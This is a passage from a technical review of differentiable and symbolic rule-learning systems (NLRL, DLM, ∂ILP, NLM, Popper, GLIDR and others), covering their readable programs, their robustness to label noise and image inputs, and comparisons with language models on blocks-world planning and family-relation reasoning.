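|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 52% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

An agent that hedges therefore acts mostly at random and loses reward, which pushes the weights towards a single clear set of rules.

"Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning" tests its method, NLRL, on walking along a cliff and on three tasks with blocks: stacking all the blocks, putting them all on the floor, and putting one particular block on another. Every task used the same rule templates, and the agent invented its own auxiliary predicates. However, the predicate top(X), "X has nothing on it", had to be supplied because definite clauses cannot express "not". The paper reports readable policies that were close to optimal and also worked with other starting positions and problem sizes.

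Zimmer and colleagues are more cautious about such readings. They point out that in earlier readable systems a person inspects the rules with high weights, but the weights are usually spread over several choices, so those rules alone may not generalise. They designed the DLM so that training produces the program as its final result.

### One condition at a time

The DLM has the layers of an NLM, with tables for each arity and the same Expand, Reduce and Permute operations. It replaces the small networks, whose outputs can depend on every table at once, with units that join two conditions by "and" or "or". During training, each condition is a weighted mixture of all the available tables P1, P2 and so on:

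```
first  = w1·P1 + w2·P2 + ...        (the weights w add up to 1)
second = v1·P1 + v2·P2 + ...        (the weights v add up to 1)
and:     first · second
or:      first + second − first · second
```

The available tables include negated tables, in which each value x becomes 1 − x, and constant tables that are always true or always false. The constants let a unit pass a predicate on unchanged, since "P and true" is the same as P. In the experiments, each group of units produced 8 new predicates, half with "and" and half with "or".

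An example from Zimmer and colleagues shows what a unit can do. Block u sits on v, while v and w sit on the floor. The unit should pick out blocks that have another block on top, so its two conditions should be "not Top" and "sits on something". Suppose that partway through training the first condition is 0.9 "not Top" and 0.1 "always true", and the second is 0.8 "sits on something" and 0.2 "Top". (These weights are made up for illustration.)

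| Object | Top | Sits on something | First condition | Second condition | Weighted "and" | With single choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| v | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| w | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| floor | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

The last column replaces each mixture with its most heavily weighted table. Both versions pick the same object here, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee this, so training has to move each mixture towards a single table.

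Zimmer and colleagues do this with the random noise and falling temperature described earlier. They draw the noise from a Gumbel distribution because adding an independent draw to each candidate's weight and picking the largest total selects each candidate exactly as often as its softmax share. Training therefore tries out definite choices, and tries the more promising ones more often. During supervised training, the noise scale shrinks from 1 to about 0.005 and the temperature falls from 1 to about 0.5, so the candidate with the largest weight is chosen more and more reliably.

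After training the DLM, they replace every mixture with its strongest table and switch to ordinary true-or-false logic. They then trace back from the output and discard every predicate it does not use. The resulting program is readable and uses less memory than the NLM. On the grandparent task with 100 people, the NLM needed 6.1 gigabytes and the DLM's program needed 1.0. With 130 people, the NLM ran out of memory, while the program needed 2.2 gigabytes. Training the DLM took 27 minutes, slightly longer than training the NLM.

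### What the programs turned out to mean

The DLM learned this program for the grandparent relation. Zimmer and colleagues gave the predicates meaningful names. IsSon(A,B) means that B is A's son, and IsGrandparent(A,B) means that B is A's grandparent.

```
IsChild1(A,B)      ← IsSon(A,B) or IsDaughter(A,B)
IsChild2(A,B)      ← IsSon(A,B) or IsDaughter(A,B)
IsGCP(A,B,C)       ← IsChild2(A,C) and IsChild2(C,B)
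IsGPC1(A,B,C)      ← IsChild1(C,A) and IsChild1(B,C)
IsGPC2(A,B,C)      ← IsGPC1(A,B,C) or IsGCP(B,A,C)
IsGP(A,B)          ← (some C: IsGPC2(A,B,C)) and (some C: IsGPC2(A,B,C))
IsGrandparent(A,B) ← IsGP(A,B) and IsGP(A,B)
```

Much of this is duplication, because the network had more units than the task needs. IsChild1 and IsChild2 are the same. IsGCP(B,A,C) requires C to be B's child and A to be C's child, which is also what IsGPC1(A,B,C) requires. Removing the copies leaves three rules:

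```
IsChild(A,B)       ← IsSon(A,B) or IsDaughter(A,B)
IsGPC1(A,B,C)      ← IsChild(C,A) and IsChild(B,C)
IsGrandparent(A,B) ← some C: IsGPC1(A,B,C)
```

Under the learned program, B is A's grandparent if B has a child C and C has a child A. This is correct for a family of any size, which no number of tests could establish. But the program looks only at sons and daughters, so it would miss a grandparent if the records listed someone's mother and did not list that person among her children.

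Their program for "has a father" is a better illustration of what reading can reveal. Here it is without three predicates that only copy others:

```
Pred1(A)     ← (some B: IsFather(A,B)) and (some B: IsMother(A,B))
Pred2(A)     ← (some B: IsFather(A,B)) or (some B: IsMother(A,B))
Pred3(A)     ← some B: IsMother(A,B)
Pred4(A)     ← Pred1(A) or Pred2(A)
Pred6(A)     ← Pred4(A) and Pred3(A)
HasFather(A) ← Pred6(A)
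```

Pred1 implies Pred2, so Pred4 means that A has at least one parent. Pred6 then means that A has at least one parent and a mother, which is the same as having a mother. The program for "has a father" therefore computes "has a mother".

All ten runs on this task scored 100 per cent, so in the randomly generated families everyone with a father presumably also has a mother. The program would be wrong about anyone with a recorded father and no recorded mother, and a larger test from the same generator would not reveal this error. Hara and Watanabe's networks that failed on all-red graphs had the same kind of fault, which was also found only by reading the formulas. Zimmer and colleagues print the program as an example of a readable rule and do not simplify it.

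Longer programs are harder to check. The one for "uncle" has 13 auxiliary predicates. As printed, one of them requires B to be both A's mother and not A's mother, which is impossible. Several others are defined with two arguments but used with three. The printed version probably omits some reordering of arguments. The program that the computer runs is exact, but a reader cannot verify it line by line from the printed text.

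### Readable policies for decision tasks

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Zimmer and colleagues trained the DLM on NLRL's three block tasks, and for putting one block on another it learned a policy that simplifies to a single rule:

```
Move(X,Y) ← (OnGoal(X,Y) or IsFloor(Y)) and not On(X,Y) and Top(X)
```

OnGoal(X,Y) means that the task is to put X on Y. The rule lets the agent move any free block that is not already on the floor to the floor, or move X to Y. The agent chooses at random among the moves that satisfy the rule. Reading the rule shows that it works with any number of blocks, since clearing towers eventually frees both X and Y. It also shows that in a large world the agent would waste moves dismantling towers that contain neither block, a weakness that tests with four blocks would hardly reveal.

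The three larger tasks come from the NLM paper. The next table gives the average reward, first with 10 objects and then with 50. "Reward only" means the system learned by trial and error. A dash means training produced no working program.

| Task | NLM (unreadable) | DLM program, reward only | Stacked DLM program, reward only | Stacked DLM program, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.939, 0.556 | 0.939, 0.559 | 0.939, 0.559 | 0.939, 0.559 |
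| Shortest path | 0.970, 0.970 | – | 0.319, 0.004 | 0.970, 0.970 |
| Blocks world | 0.888, 0.153 | – | – | 0.894, 0.230 |

The readable program did as well as the NLM on sorting. NLRL scored lower on 10 numbers, at 0.866, and ran out of memory on 50 numbers and on both other tasks.

When Zimmer and colleagues let the DLM keep its mixtures, it found good policies for paths and the blocks world that did at least as well as the NLM's. But they could not turn those mixtures into a program. Forcing single choices early in training conflicted with the sequence of lessons, as described earlier, and by the end of training the mixtures were too far from any good program to convert into one.

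Differentiable Logic Machines builds deeper programs by training a stack of DLMs one at a time. After each DLM is trained, its program is extracted, and the predicates it invented are given to a new DLM as additional input facts. This repeats until the program solves the task or stops improving. An imperfect program can still contain useful predicates for the next DLM.

Trained on reward alone, the stack produced a readable but poor path-finding program. The first version of the paper gave it a success rate of 72.8 per cent on graphs of 10 nodes and 24.4 per cent on graphs of 50, while the unreadable networks solved every problem. The published version of 2023 reports rewards instead of success rates, and these are lower than in the first version, at 0.319 instead of 0.695 on the smaller graphs and 0.004 instead of 0.206 on the larger. In the first version, a failed attempt earned a reward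 of about −0.04. If that still holds, the newer rewards correspond to success rates of about 36 and 4 per cent.

The stack did succeed when Zimmer and colleagues trained it to predict the recorded moves of a policy that already worked, such as the DLM with its mixtures intact. The resulting path-finding program matched the unreadable networks at both sizes. This suggests that the DLM can represent a good program for these tasks but fails to learn one from a reward at the end of each attempt.

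In the blocks world, the stack trained only on worlds of 7 blocks and produced a program that solved every test problem with 10 and 50 blocks. If each move lowers the reward by 0.01, as in the NLM paper, the program's reward of 0.230 means it took about 77 moves for 50 blocks. The NLM needed about 85, and putting every block on the ground before building the towers would take about 81. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that forcing the policy into a program helped it generalise. This is plausible, but the figures come from the best run of each system, and the program learned from a teacher while the NLM did not.

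The program needed four DLMs of eight layers each. Zimmer and colleagues also give a human expert's policy for the same task, which has about twenty rules with names such as WellPlaced and ShouldMove, and a patient reader can follow it. The learned program is readable line by line, since each line is a simple logical statement, but each of its 32 layers can hold several invented predicates without names. The evidence that it works for 50 blocks still comes from testing it on random worlds.

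## What happens with mislabelled data, images and new tasks?

∂ILP still learned several simple rules when a tenth of its labels were wrong, and both ∂ILP and the NLM solved small tasks when given images of handwritten digits instead of exact facts. Other researchers have since tried the NLM on Sudoku and built new rule learners for messier data, but they rarely tested on problems larger than those in training.

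### Training with wrong labels

Evans and Grefenstette switched the labels of a random share of the examples, from positive to negative or the reverse, and kept the same labels wrong throughout training. They then measured the mean squared error on correctly labelled test data, which equals the share of wrong answers if every answer is a firm yes or no.

| Task | 5% of labels wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
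|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 0 | 0 | 0.117 | 0.425 | 0.686 |
| Less than | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.486 |
| List membership | 0 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Son | 0 | 0.065 | 0.171 | 0.400 | 0.483 |
| Connectedness | 0 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.250 | 0.483 |
| Undirected edge | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.302 |

"Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data" states that ∂ILP still finds a perfect answer on five of the six tasks when 10 per cent of the training data is mislabelled, but its figures show errors on two. At 20 per cent, the error on every task is above the 0.0001 allowed on clean data. Whether this is still the "reasonable performance" the paper promised depends on the task. An error of 0.005 on "less than" is small, while 0.171 on "son" means that roughly one answer in six is wrong.

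∂ILP probably handles mislabelled data better because its rules cannot name specific objects. Suppose a wrong label marks 7 as less than 3. No rule can make an exception for that one pair, so a program that accepts it must accept other false pairs too, which usually makes it fit the data worse overall. But with enough wrong labels, a wrong general rule can fit the data better than the right one.

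The six tasks are easy for ∂ILP, which learned each of them in all 200 runs on clean data. Only "son" needs an auxiliary predicate, and it had the largest error at 10 per cent. The test therefore gives little evidence about tasks such as "fizz", which ∂ILP fails to learn in nine runs out of ten even with perfect labels. Dong and colleagues did not test the NLM with wrong labels.

Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026), in *ANDRE*, went further with label noise. Their system, ANDRE, learns whether a rule should include each possible condition, include its negation or leave it out. To combine the conditions' values, it replaces the product with a weighted average that strongly favours the lowest value. Multiplying ten values of 0.9 gives 0.35, while ANDRE's average gives 0.9. Evans and Grefenstette had found that products worked best, but the facts in their tests were exactly true or false. Sharifi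 and colleagues used inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and when they put products back into ANDRE, its average accuracy fell from 92 to 76 per cent.

In the noise tests, each example gives probabilities for a list of conditions b1, b2 and so on, with a true-or-false label. The simplest rule is "b9 and not b1". The other two rules add one and two alternatives to it. The baseline is DFORL, an earlier differentiable rule learner. The table shows some of the 14 settings:

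| Rule | Training examples | Wrong labels | ANDRE's accuracy | DFORL's accuracy | Did ANDRE find the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 200 | 10% | 86% | 66% | Yes |
| Simplest | 200 | 25% | 71% | 60% | Yes |
| Simplest | 200 | 30% | 61% | 58% | No |
| One alternative | 500 | 5% | 90% | 56% | Yes |
| One alternative | 500 | 25% | 72% | 54% | Yes |
| One alternative | 500 | 35% | 55% | 51% | No |
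| Two alternatives | 1,000 | 15% | 76% | 48% | Yes |
| Two alternatives | 1,000 | 20% | 71% | 48% | No |

ANDRE found the rule in 9 of the 14 settings and DFORL in one. ANDRE's accuracy was only 71 or 72 per cent in two settings where it found exactly the right rule. The test labels were apparently wrong as often as the training labels, in which case even the correct rule could score only about 75 per cent in those settings. Whether a system found the rule is therefore a better measure than its accuracy.

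These rules have no variables, so they don't refer to objects whose number could grow. Sharifi and colleagues also ran ANDRE on ten standard tasks with exact data, including connectedness, and it learned a correct program for each. Although they describe ANDRE as needing no rule templates, for connectedness it started from a list of five possible conditions, which leaves at most 3^5 = 243 candidates for each rule. Such a short list narrows the search much as a template would.

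### Digits instead of facts

To handle images, Evans and Grefenstette connected ∂ILP to a classifier that they had pretrained on handwritten digits and kept fixed. Given a picture of a 2, the classifier might assign 0.8 to image(2) and 0.1 each to image(4) and image(5). ∂ILP includes these values in its starting valuation, along with exact facts such as zero(0) and succ(0,1), and then runs forward chaining as usual.

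For the "less than" task on pairs of digits, one of the programs that ∂ILP found was:

```
target()   ← image2(X), pred1(X)
pred1(X)   ← image1(Y), pred2(Y,X)
pred2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Y)
pred2(X,Y) ← pred2(Z,Y), pred2(X,Z)
```

Here pred2 is the "less than" relation, built by joining successor links. The first two rules apply it to the numbers in the left and right pictures.

Evans and Grefenstette withheld up to 70 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits from training, along with every picture of those pairs, and ∂ILP did about as well as before. The ordinary network's performance fell on the same test, as described in the first section, partly because it had to work out the order of the numbers from the labels, while ∂ILP received that order through the succ facts. The test covers new combinations of digits, not larger numbers.

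Their pass mark is 96 per cent, the share of pairs in which the classifier reads both digits correctly. The correct rule can score higher because many misreadings do no harm. Mistaking a 2 for a 3 doesn't matter if the other digit is 7. If a misread digit is equally likely to look like any of the other nine, the correct rule gets about 98.5 per cent of random pairs right. The pass mark is therefore low enough for some wrong rules to pass. A model that could follow at most eight successor links would be wrong only when comparing 0 with 9, and would still score about 97.5 per cent.

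Dong and colleagues put a handwritten digit on each node of a graph and asked which nodes are next to a 0. They trained the image network and the NLM together on 100,000 graphs of 10 nodes, and the combined model was about 99.4 per cent accurate on 1,000 graphs of 50 nodes. They give no score for 10-node graphs, so we can't tell whether accuracy fell on the larger graphs.

### Telling a wrong rule from a misread image

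A score of 99.4 per cent could come from a correct rule and a few misread digits, or from a slightly wrong rule and perfect reading. The NLM's results on exact inputs favour the first explanation. It scored 100 per cent at both sizes on "next to a red node", which has the same logical form as "next to a 0". Small reading errors would also be enough to explain the gap. If a node has three neighbours and the image network misjudges whether a digit is 0 in 0.2 per cent of cases, about 0.6 per cent of the answers will be wrong. But Dong and colleagues don't report how well the image network read the digits, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

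The most direct way to tell whether errors come from the image classifier or the rule is to replace the pictures with the true digits and run the reasoning part again. Any remaining errors must come from the rule. This is easy with ∂ILP's fixed classifier, whose outputs have known meanings. It is harder when the classifier and the reasoning part train together, because nothing forces a particular output to stand for a particular digit.

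When Evans and Grefenstette let ∂ILP learn the link between the classifier's internal values and the symbols 0 to 9, the symbols did not always match the digits. On the task of recognising 0, the system identified zeros reliably but did not distinguish the other digits, since the task didn't require it. On the task of deciding whether two digits are equal, it sometimes used the symbol 2 for pictures of 1 and the symbol 1 for pictures of 2. For the predecessor relation, it assigned each picture of n to the symbol 9 − n, which turns "one less than" into "one more than", and then used succ. The answers were right, but anyone reading the program without knowing which symbol stood for which digit would misunderstand it.

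If a person supplies the rules, errors can come only from misreading the input. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) describes tests on adding handwritten numbers of up to ten digits, in which a network reads the digits and fixed logic does the carrying. The sum is always correct for the digits as read. Accuracy stayed high for longer numbers because reading one digit is no harder in a long number than in a short one. But when the logic computed "and" by multiplying, training sometimes settled on a poor solution for the larger problems.

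Marra and colleagues cite work in which systems with jointly trained neural and symbolic parts outperformed ordinary networks on longer digit sequences, and on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more disks, than those in training.

### Learning rules without labelled parts

∂ILP's image tests depend on a classifier already trained on labelled digits. Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, call this "label leakage", because the learner receives the names of the parts its rules describe. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) makes the same objection and proposes a system that learns rules from images without such names.

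Gao and colleagues' system, NeurRL, works on sequences of measurements. It cuts each sequence into short overlapping pieces and groups similar pieces into a few patterns. It also divides the sequence into about ten regions, then learns rules about which pattern occurs in which region. NeurRL learns the groups and the rules together, using labels only for whole sequences. One rule it learned classifies a heart recording as positive if the signal falls around points 15 to 25 and rises around points 30 to 40. Of the recordings that satisfy this rule, 83 per cent are positive, and the rule covers 89 per cent of all positive recordings.

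They compared NeurRL with three earlier classifiers on 13 public datasets, ranging from 56 to 9,236 sequences. NeurRL's network averaged just under 90 per cent accuracy, and the earlier classifiers averaged 86, 80 and 72 per cent. The network was the most accurate on seven datasets. The rules extracted from it averaged 84 per cent, slightly below the best earlier classifier.

Gao and colleagues did not test on sequences longer than those in training. The rules refer to numbered regions, so it isn't obvious how they should apply to a longer recording. The perfect score on made-up signals is also weak evidence, since each class had only two training and two test sequences.

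### Sudoku

*Neuro-Symbolic Sudoku Solver* (Hathidara and Pandey, 2023) applied the NLM to Sudoku, in which every row, column and 3×3 block must contain each number from 1 to 9. The network received three predicates rather than the grid itself. They indicate whether a number already occurs in a given row, a given column, and the block containing a given cell. At each move, the network chose a cell and a number. If an empty cell had no possible number left, the grid went back to its starting position.

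They took solved grids and emptied a few cells, increasing the number as training went on. The table shows how often the network completed the grid within a limit on moves:

| Empty cells | 80 or 81 moves | 150 moves | 400 moves | 729 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| 8 | 68% | 92% | 98% | 100% |

The network clearly learned something. An agent that picked at random among the 729 combinations of a cell and a number, with wrong moves having no effect, would fill 8 cells within 729 moves only about 3 per cent of the time. But a network that had learned the right rule would need 8 moves, and this one failed on about a third of these grids even with ten times as many. With so few empty cells, the row, column and block usually leave only one possible number, so the three given predicates are almost enough to determine each move.

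Hathidara and Pandey report 100 per cent accuracy for 3 to 10 empty cells, but that result depends on the generous limit. A published puzzle usually leaves around 50 cells empty, and many of them can't be filled by checking one row, column and block. The grid was always 9×9, so the number of objects never changed, and Hathidara and Pandey report no test with more empty cells than in training. An ordinary search program solved the same grids in about 0.00045 seconds, while the NLM took up to 2 seconds.

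### Knowledge bases

Many newer rule learners use *knowledge graphs*, which are large collections of facts such as "Ann is Ben's aunt". Researchers hide some of the facts, train the system on the rest, and ask it to predict the hidden ones, for example by ranking everyone in the graph as a possible nephew of Ann. The hidden facts concern the same people as the visible ones, so a good score shows that the rules predict well in that graph, but not whether they would work in a larger one. Real records also contain gaps and mistakes, so there is usually no exact rule to find.

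*GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) can learn rules of more shapes than most earlier systems. Those systems could learn only chains, in which each condition links one variable to the next, as in the grandparent rule. GLIDR allows one condition for every pair of variables, so a rule with four variables can have up to six conditions. These rules can include branches and loops, as in the friendship rule that ∂ILP can't express.

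To evaluate a rule, GLIDR keeps a list of possible objects for each variable and repeatedly removes those that no longer fit some condition. This is exact for rules without loops. If a rule has a loop, every list can still contain candidates even though no combination of them satisfies the whole rule, and GLIDR then accepts a false conclusion. GLIDR also checks conditions only against the given facts, not its own conclusions, so it cannot reason in several steps as ∂ILP does.

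The next table compares GLIDR with the best earlier rule learner on each measure. "Ranked first" is the share of hidden facts for which the right answer came first. The *mean reciprocal rank* averages scores of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second place, and so on.

| Data | Ranked first: earlier best | Ranked first: GLIDR | Ranked first: GLIDR's extracted rules | Mean reciprocal rank: earlier best | Mean reciprocal rank: GLIDR |
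|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family (3,007 people) | 91.0% | 93.2% | 68.4% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Kinships (104 people) | 49.5% | 73.5% | 61.7% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| UMLS (135 medical concepts) | 66.0% | 87.8% | 71.2% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FB15k-237 (14,541 entities) | 25.5% | 18.6% | – | 0.34 | 0.20 |

On the first three datasets, GLIDR's mean reciprocal rank is lower than its share of first places. The two figures can't both come from the same rankings, because each first place has a reciprocal rank of 1, so the mean must be at least the share of first places. On mean reciprocal rank, GLIDR leads clearly only on Kinships.

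The extracted rules lose up to 25 points. For example, under GLIDR's rule for "niece", X is Y's niece if Y is X's aunt or uncle, X is also the niece of some Z, and Y is Z's brother. The last condition requires Y to be a man, so the rule misses every case where Y is X's aunt.

Johnson and colleagues also changed the relation in a random share of the training facts, for instance from "aunt" to "son". GLIDR's scores fell only slightly when fewer than half the facts were wrong. This noise is milder than flipping true-or-false labels, which contain no information when half of them are wrong. With half the facts in a family graph wrong, the errors are spread over eleven other relations, so the correct relation is still the most common.

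Plain accuracy can be even less informative on such data. Sharifi and colleagues ran ANDRE on a dataset about which countries and regions lie in which larger regions. It learned a sensible rule, that X1 lies in X2 if X1 lies in some X3 that lies in X2, which was correct on 99.30 per cent of the evaluation examples. It also learned a nonsensical rule, that X1 lies in X2 if X2 lies in some X3 that borders X1, which scored 99.28 per cent. Almost all pairs of places are false examples, so a rule that never applies also scores about 99 per cent.

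GLIDR's rules contain no names, so they could run on a different and larger family without retraining. Johnson and colleagues point this out but did not test it. The computation would grow quickly with the size of the family, because GLIDR checks every candidate answer separately. Ranking the answers for FB15k-237 took about 40 hours on four graphics processors.

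## How do symbolic rule learners and language models compare today?

In 2017 Evans and Grefenstette presented ∂ILP as an improvement on both symbolic ILP and ordinary neural networks. Both have since become much stronger. Symbolic learners can tolerate wrong labels and solve some of ∂ILP's tasks hundreds of times faster than ∂ILP, and language models can write the rules for such tasks as a program.

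### Metagol's infinite loops

Evans and Grefenstette ran the symbolic system Metagol on their 20 tasks with the same limit as ∂ILP, 24 hours on an ordinary workstation. Metagol solved 17 and failed on connectedness and cyclicity in graphs and on relatedness in a family tree. One of Metagol's authors helped them trace all three failures to infinite loops.

Metagol enters the loop because it reasons backwards from the example it has to explain. Suppose a graph has edges from a to b and from b back to a, and a candidate rule says that X is connected to Y if an edge leads from X to some Z that is connected to Y. To show that a is connected to c, Metagol can follow the edge to b and try to show that b is connected to c, then follow the edge back to a, which returns it to the original question. ∂ILP reasons forwards from the facts, so a cycle only produces conclusions it already has. The three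 failures therefore show an advantage of forward chaining, which a symbolic learner could also use, rather than of gradient descent.

Evans and Grefenstette warn that the scores of ∂ILP and Metagol are not directly comparable, because the systems need different kinds of template and Metagol's is more specific. But ∂ILP gets credit for a task even if only some of its runs solved it, and the 20 tasks exclude the chess and robot-waiter problems, which Metagol can solve.

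### How Popper searches

*Learning programs by learning from failures* introduced the symbolic system Popper in 2020. Popper proposes a program, tests it on the examples, and uses each failure to rule out other programs. Zhang and colleagues describe it as roughly an upgrade of Metagol.

The two wrong rules for even numbers from the first section illustrate this. The rule even(X) ← zero(X) explains only even(0). Adding conditions can't make it cover more numbers, so Popper rules out every version of the rule with extra conditions. The rule even(X) ← succ(Y,X) accepts odd numbers. Adding rules to a program never removes a conclusion, so Popper rules out every program that contains this rule.

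The proposals come from a solver for *answer set programming*, which finds combinations that satisfy a list of logical constraints. *Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* (2025) explains that the solver starts with the smallest programs and moves to larger ones when it runs out of those. Popper tests each proposal in Prolog, a language in which programs are written as if-then rules. It keeps any program that explains at least one positive example and no negative ones, then looks for the smallest combination of these programs that explains every positive example.

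Popper cannot build a recursive definition from rules it finds separately. The rule even(X) ← even(Y), succ2(Y,X) explains no examples on its own, because it needs another rule that establishes even(0). The solver must propose both rules in one program, which makes recursive definitions harder to find.

The original Popper needed a program that fitted every example. According to *HyDI* (2026), which uses Popper to help classify chemical compounds, it can now tolerate noise by minimising description length, which is the length of the program plus a penalty for its mistakes. If someone wrongly lists 7 as even, accepting one mistake adds less to this total than writing enough rules to single out 7. Popper's tolerance of noise weakens one of the main arguments for ∂ILP. But Evans and Grefenstette's noise results cover only ∂ILP, so they don't show how the newer Popper would do on the same wrong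 labels.

### Popper and ∂ILP on the same tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran five rule learners on four of ∂ILP's tasks, with 100 positive and 100 negative examples for each. The table gives the average learning time in seconds over ten repeats. Aleph is an older symbolic system.

| Task | Popper | Metagol | Aleph | dNL-ILP | ∂ILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 1.2 | 1.5 (failed) | 0.03 (failed) | 10 | 1,333 |
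| List membership | 3.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 (failed) | 8 | 849 |
| Grandparent | 3.5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 17 | 1,098 |
| Undirected edge | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.02 | 12 | 469 |

"Failed" means an accuracy of 50 per cent, the score for finding no rule. All the other scores were 100 per cent. ∂ILP took about 110 to 1,100 times as long as Popper to reach the same accuracy.

∂ILP's perfect score on even numbers is surprising because fewer than half of Evans and Grefenstette's runs found the "plus two" program, which Zhang and colleagues give as the example solution. At that rate, ten successes in a row would happen less than once in a thousand attempts. Zhang and colleagues may have restarted failed runs or used other settings, but they do not describe their settings for ∂ILP. They tested none of the three tasks on which Metagol looped and did not run a neural logic machine.

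Two robot tasks tested how the symbolic systems cope with larger problems. In the first, a robot has to reach the right-hand edge of a grid from any starting point, which takes a recursive program of two rules. Popper learned this program perfectly on grids from 10 to 100 squares wide and was the fastest of the three symbolic systems. In the second, the robot moves a fixed number of steps, and each extra step adds a condition to the rule. Popper took 16 seconds to learn a rule for five steps and could not learn a longer one within the 60-second limit. Its search time therefore depends mainly on the length of the program.

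Popper also relies on its user to narrow the search. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) reports that learning a whole robot task as one program would make the search unmanageably large. Instead, a person lists the predicates in the order Popper should learn them, and Popper reuses each learned definition in the next. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) tried three symbolic learners in the same rule-learning system, and Metagol did best because its metarules narrow the search most.

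### Language models that reason in text

Dong and colleagues compared the NLM with a memory network in 2019. Today the strongest neural rivals are large language models. A language model can answer a logical question directly, reason in text before answering, or write a program for a computer to run.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 planning questions. Reasoning in text and larger model size both improved answers to questions about single steps, such as which actions are possible now. They made little difference on questions about whether any sequence of actions could reach a given state, which is a form of the reachability problem in graphs. Most of the models did no better overall when they could also keep files of the states they had visited and those still to explore.

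The larger commercial models have improved quickly at the blocks world. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 45 new problems with up to 477 blocks. The models received a formal description of the problem and the legal moves, and could reason in text but not run programs. For comparison, they gave three classical planners, which are programs that search for a plan, 30 minutes per problem. The last column shows the results after they replaced all the names with random strings:

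| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 34 | 31 |
| Best classical planner | 29 | 29 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 problems, or 76 per cent of the total, short of the NLM's standard of solving every problem. But the NLM's largest test had 50 blocks. Gemini often used the simple strategy described earlier of dismantling every tower and then building the new ones, which always works. Many of its failures probably came from errors in carrying out this strategy over hundreds of steps, not from lacking a correct rule.

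*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of blocks that had to end up in the target tower from 4 to 220. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100 such blocks, then began to fail intermittently. It produced valid plans for about 58 per cent of the problems. Two classical planners got no further than about 25 target blocks under a 60-second limit. The paper describes Gemini's valid plans as always optimal, which conflicts with its report that Gemini solved 21 per cent of the problems optimally.

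Other tests give very different results. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 hard blocks-world problems, while the better of two classical planners solved 22 within 300 seconds per problem. In Jiang, Huang and colleagues' *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved at most 20 per cent of problems with 30 blocks. These models are lighter than GPT-5.2 and received the problems in English instead of formal notation, so either difference could explain the gap. The models tested also already have newer successors.

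### How errors build up along a chain

Family relations test inference depth more directly. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Reason Popper-ly*, used short stories about families and asked how two of the people were related. The answer depends on a chain of 2 to 10 relations, such as "sister of the father of". The table shows the percentage of correct answers by the length of the chain:

| Method | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 |
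|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning in text | 87 | 74 | 65 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning in text | 89 | 78 | 68 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 extracts the facts, exact rules combine them | 93 | 80 | 72 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 reasons in text, exact rules correct its steps | 93 | 85 | 80 | 75 |

GPT-5.4's scores in the second row are close to what a constant error rate would give. If it made a mistake 7 per cent of the time when combining two relations, it would score about 90, 78, 67 and 56 per cent, because small errors compound along a chain as they do across the pairs of a graph.

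The third row shows that combining relations is only one source of error. Even with exact rules, 30 per cent of the answers about the longest chains were wrong, mainly because the model had misread or missed facts in the story. The NLM received its facts in exact form, so its perfect scores on family trees are not comparable with these results.

Popper supplied the exact rules, but Chen and Ma restricted it to single facts, such as that a father's sister is an aunt, and filled in any missing ones from a correct table. The improvement from 60 to 75 per cent shows the value of having exact rules, but is only weak evidence that Popper can learn them.

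### Writing a program instead

A language model that writes a program has to get the rule right only once, and the computer then applies it without error. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), the model writes one program for each kind of planning problem, and that program handles every problem of that kind.

Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, also proved that such programs work at every size. In one of their examples, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where he has to tighten some loose nuts. Spanners lie along the path, and each works only once. The general strategy is to pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut. Stein and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Sol to write its program in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The model then had to prove that,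 for every valid problem, each action in the program's plan is possible when its turn comes and the plan achieves the goal. Lean accepted the proofs for 12 of 13 kinds of problem.

The proof covers problems with any number of objects, but a person has to define which problems are valid, for example by requiring enough working spanners. If the definition allows even one unsolvable problem, the theorem is false, so no proof exists. The model is also given a formal description of the legal actions, so it does not have to learn the rules of the world from examples.

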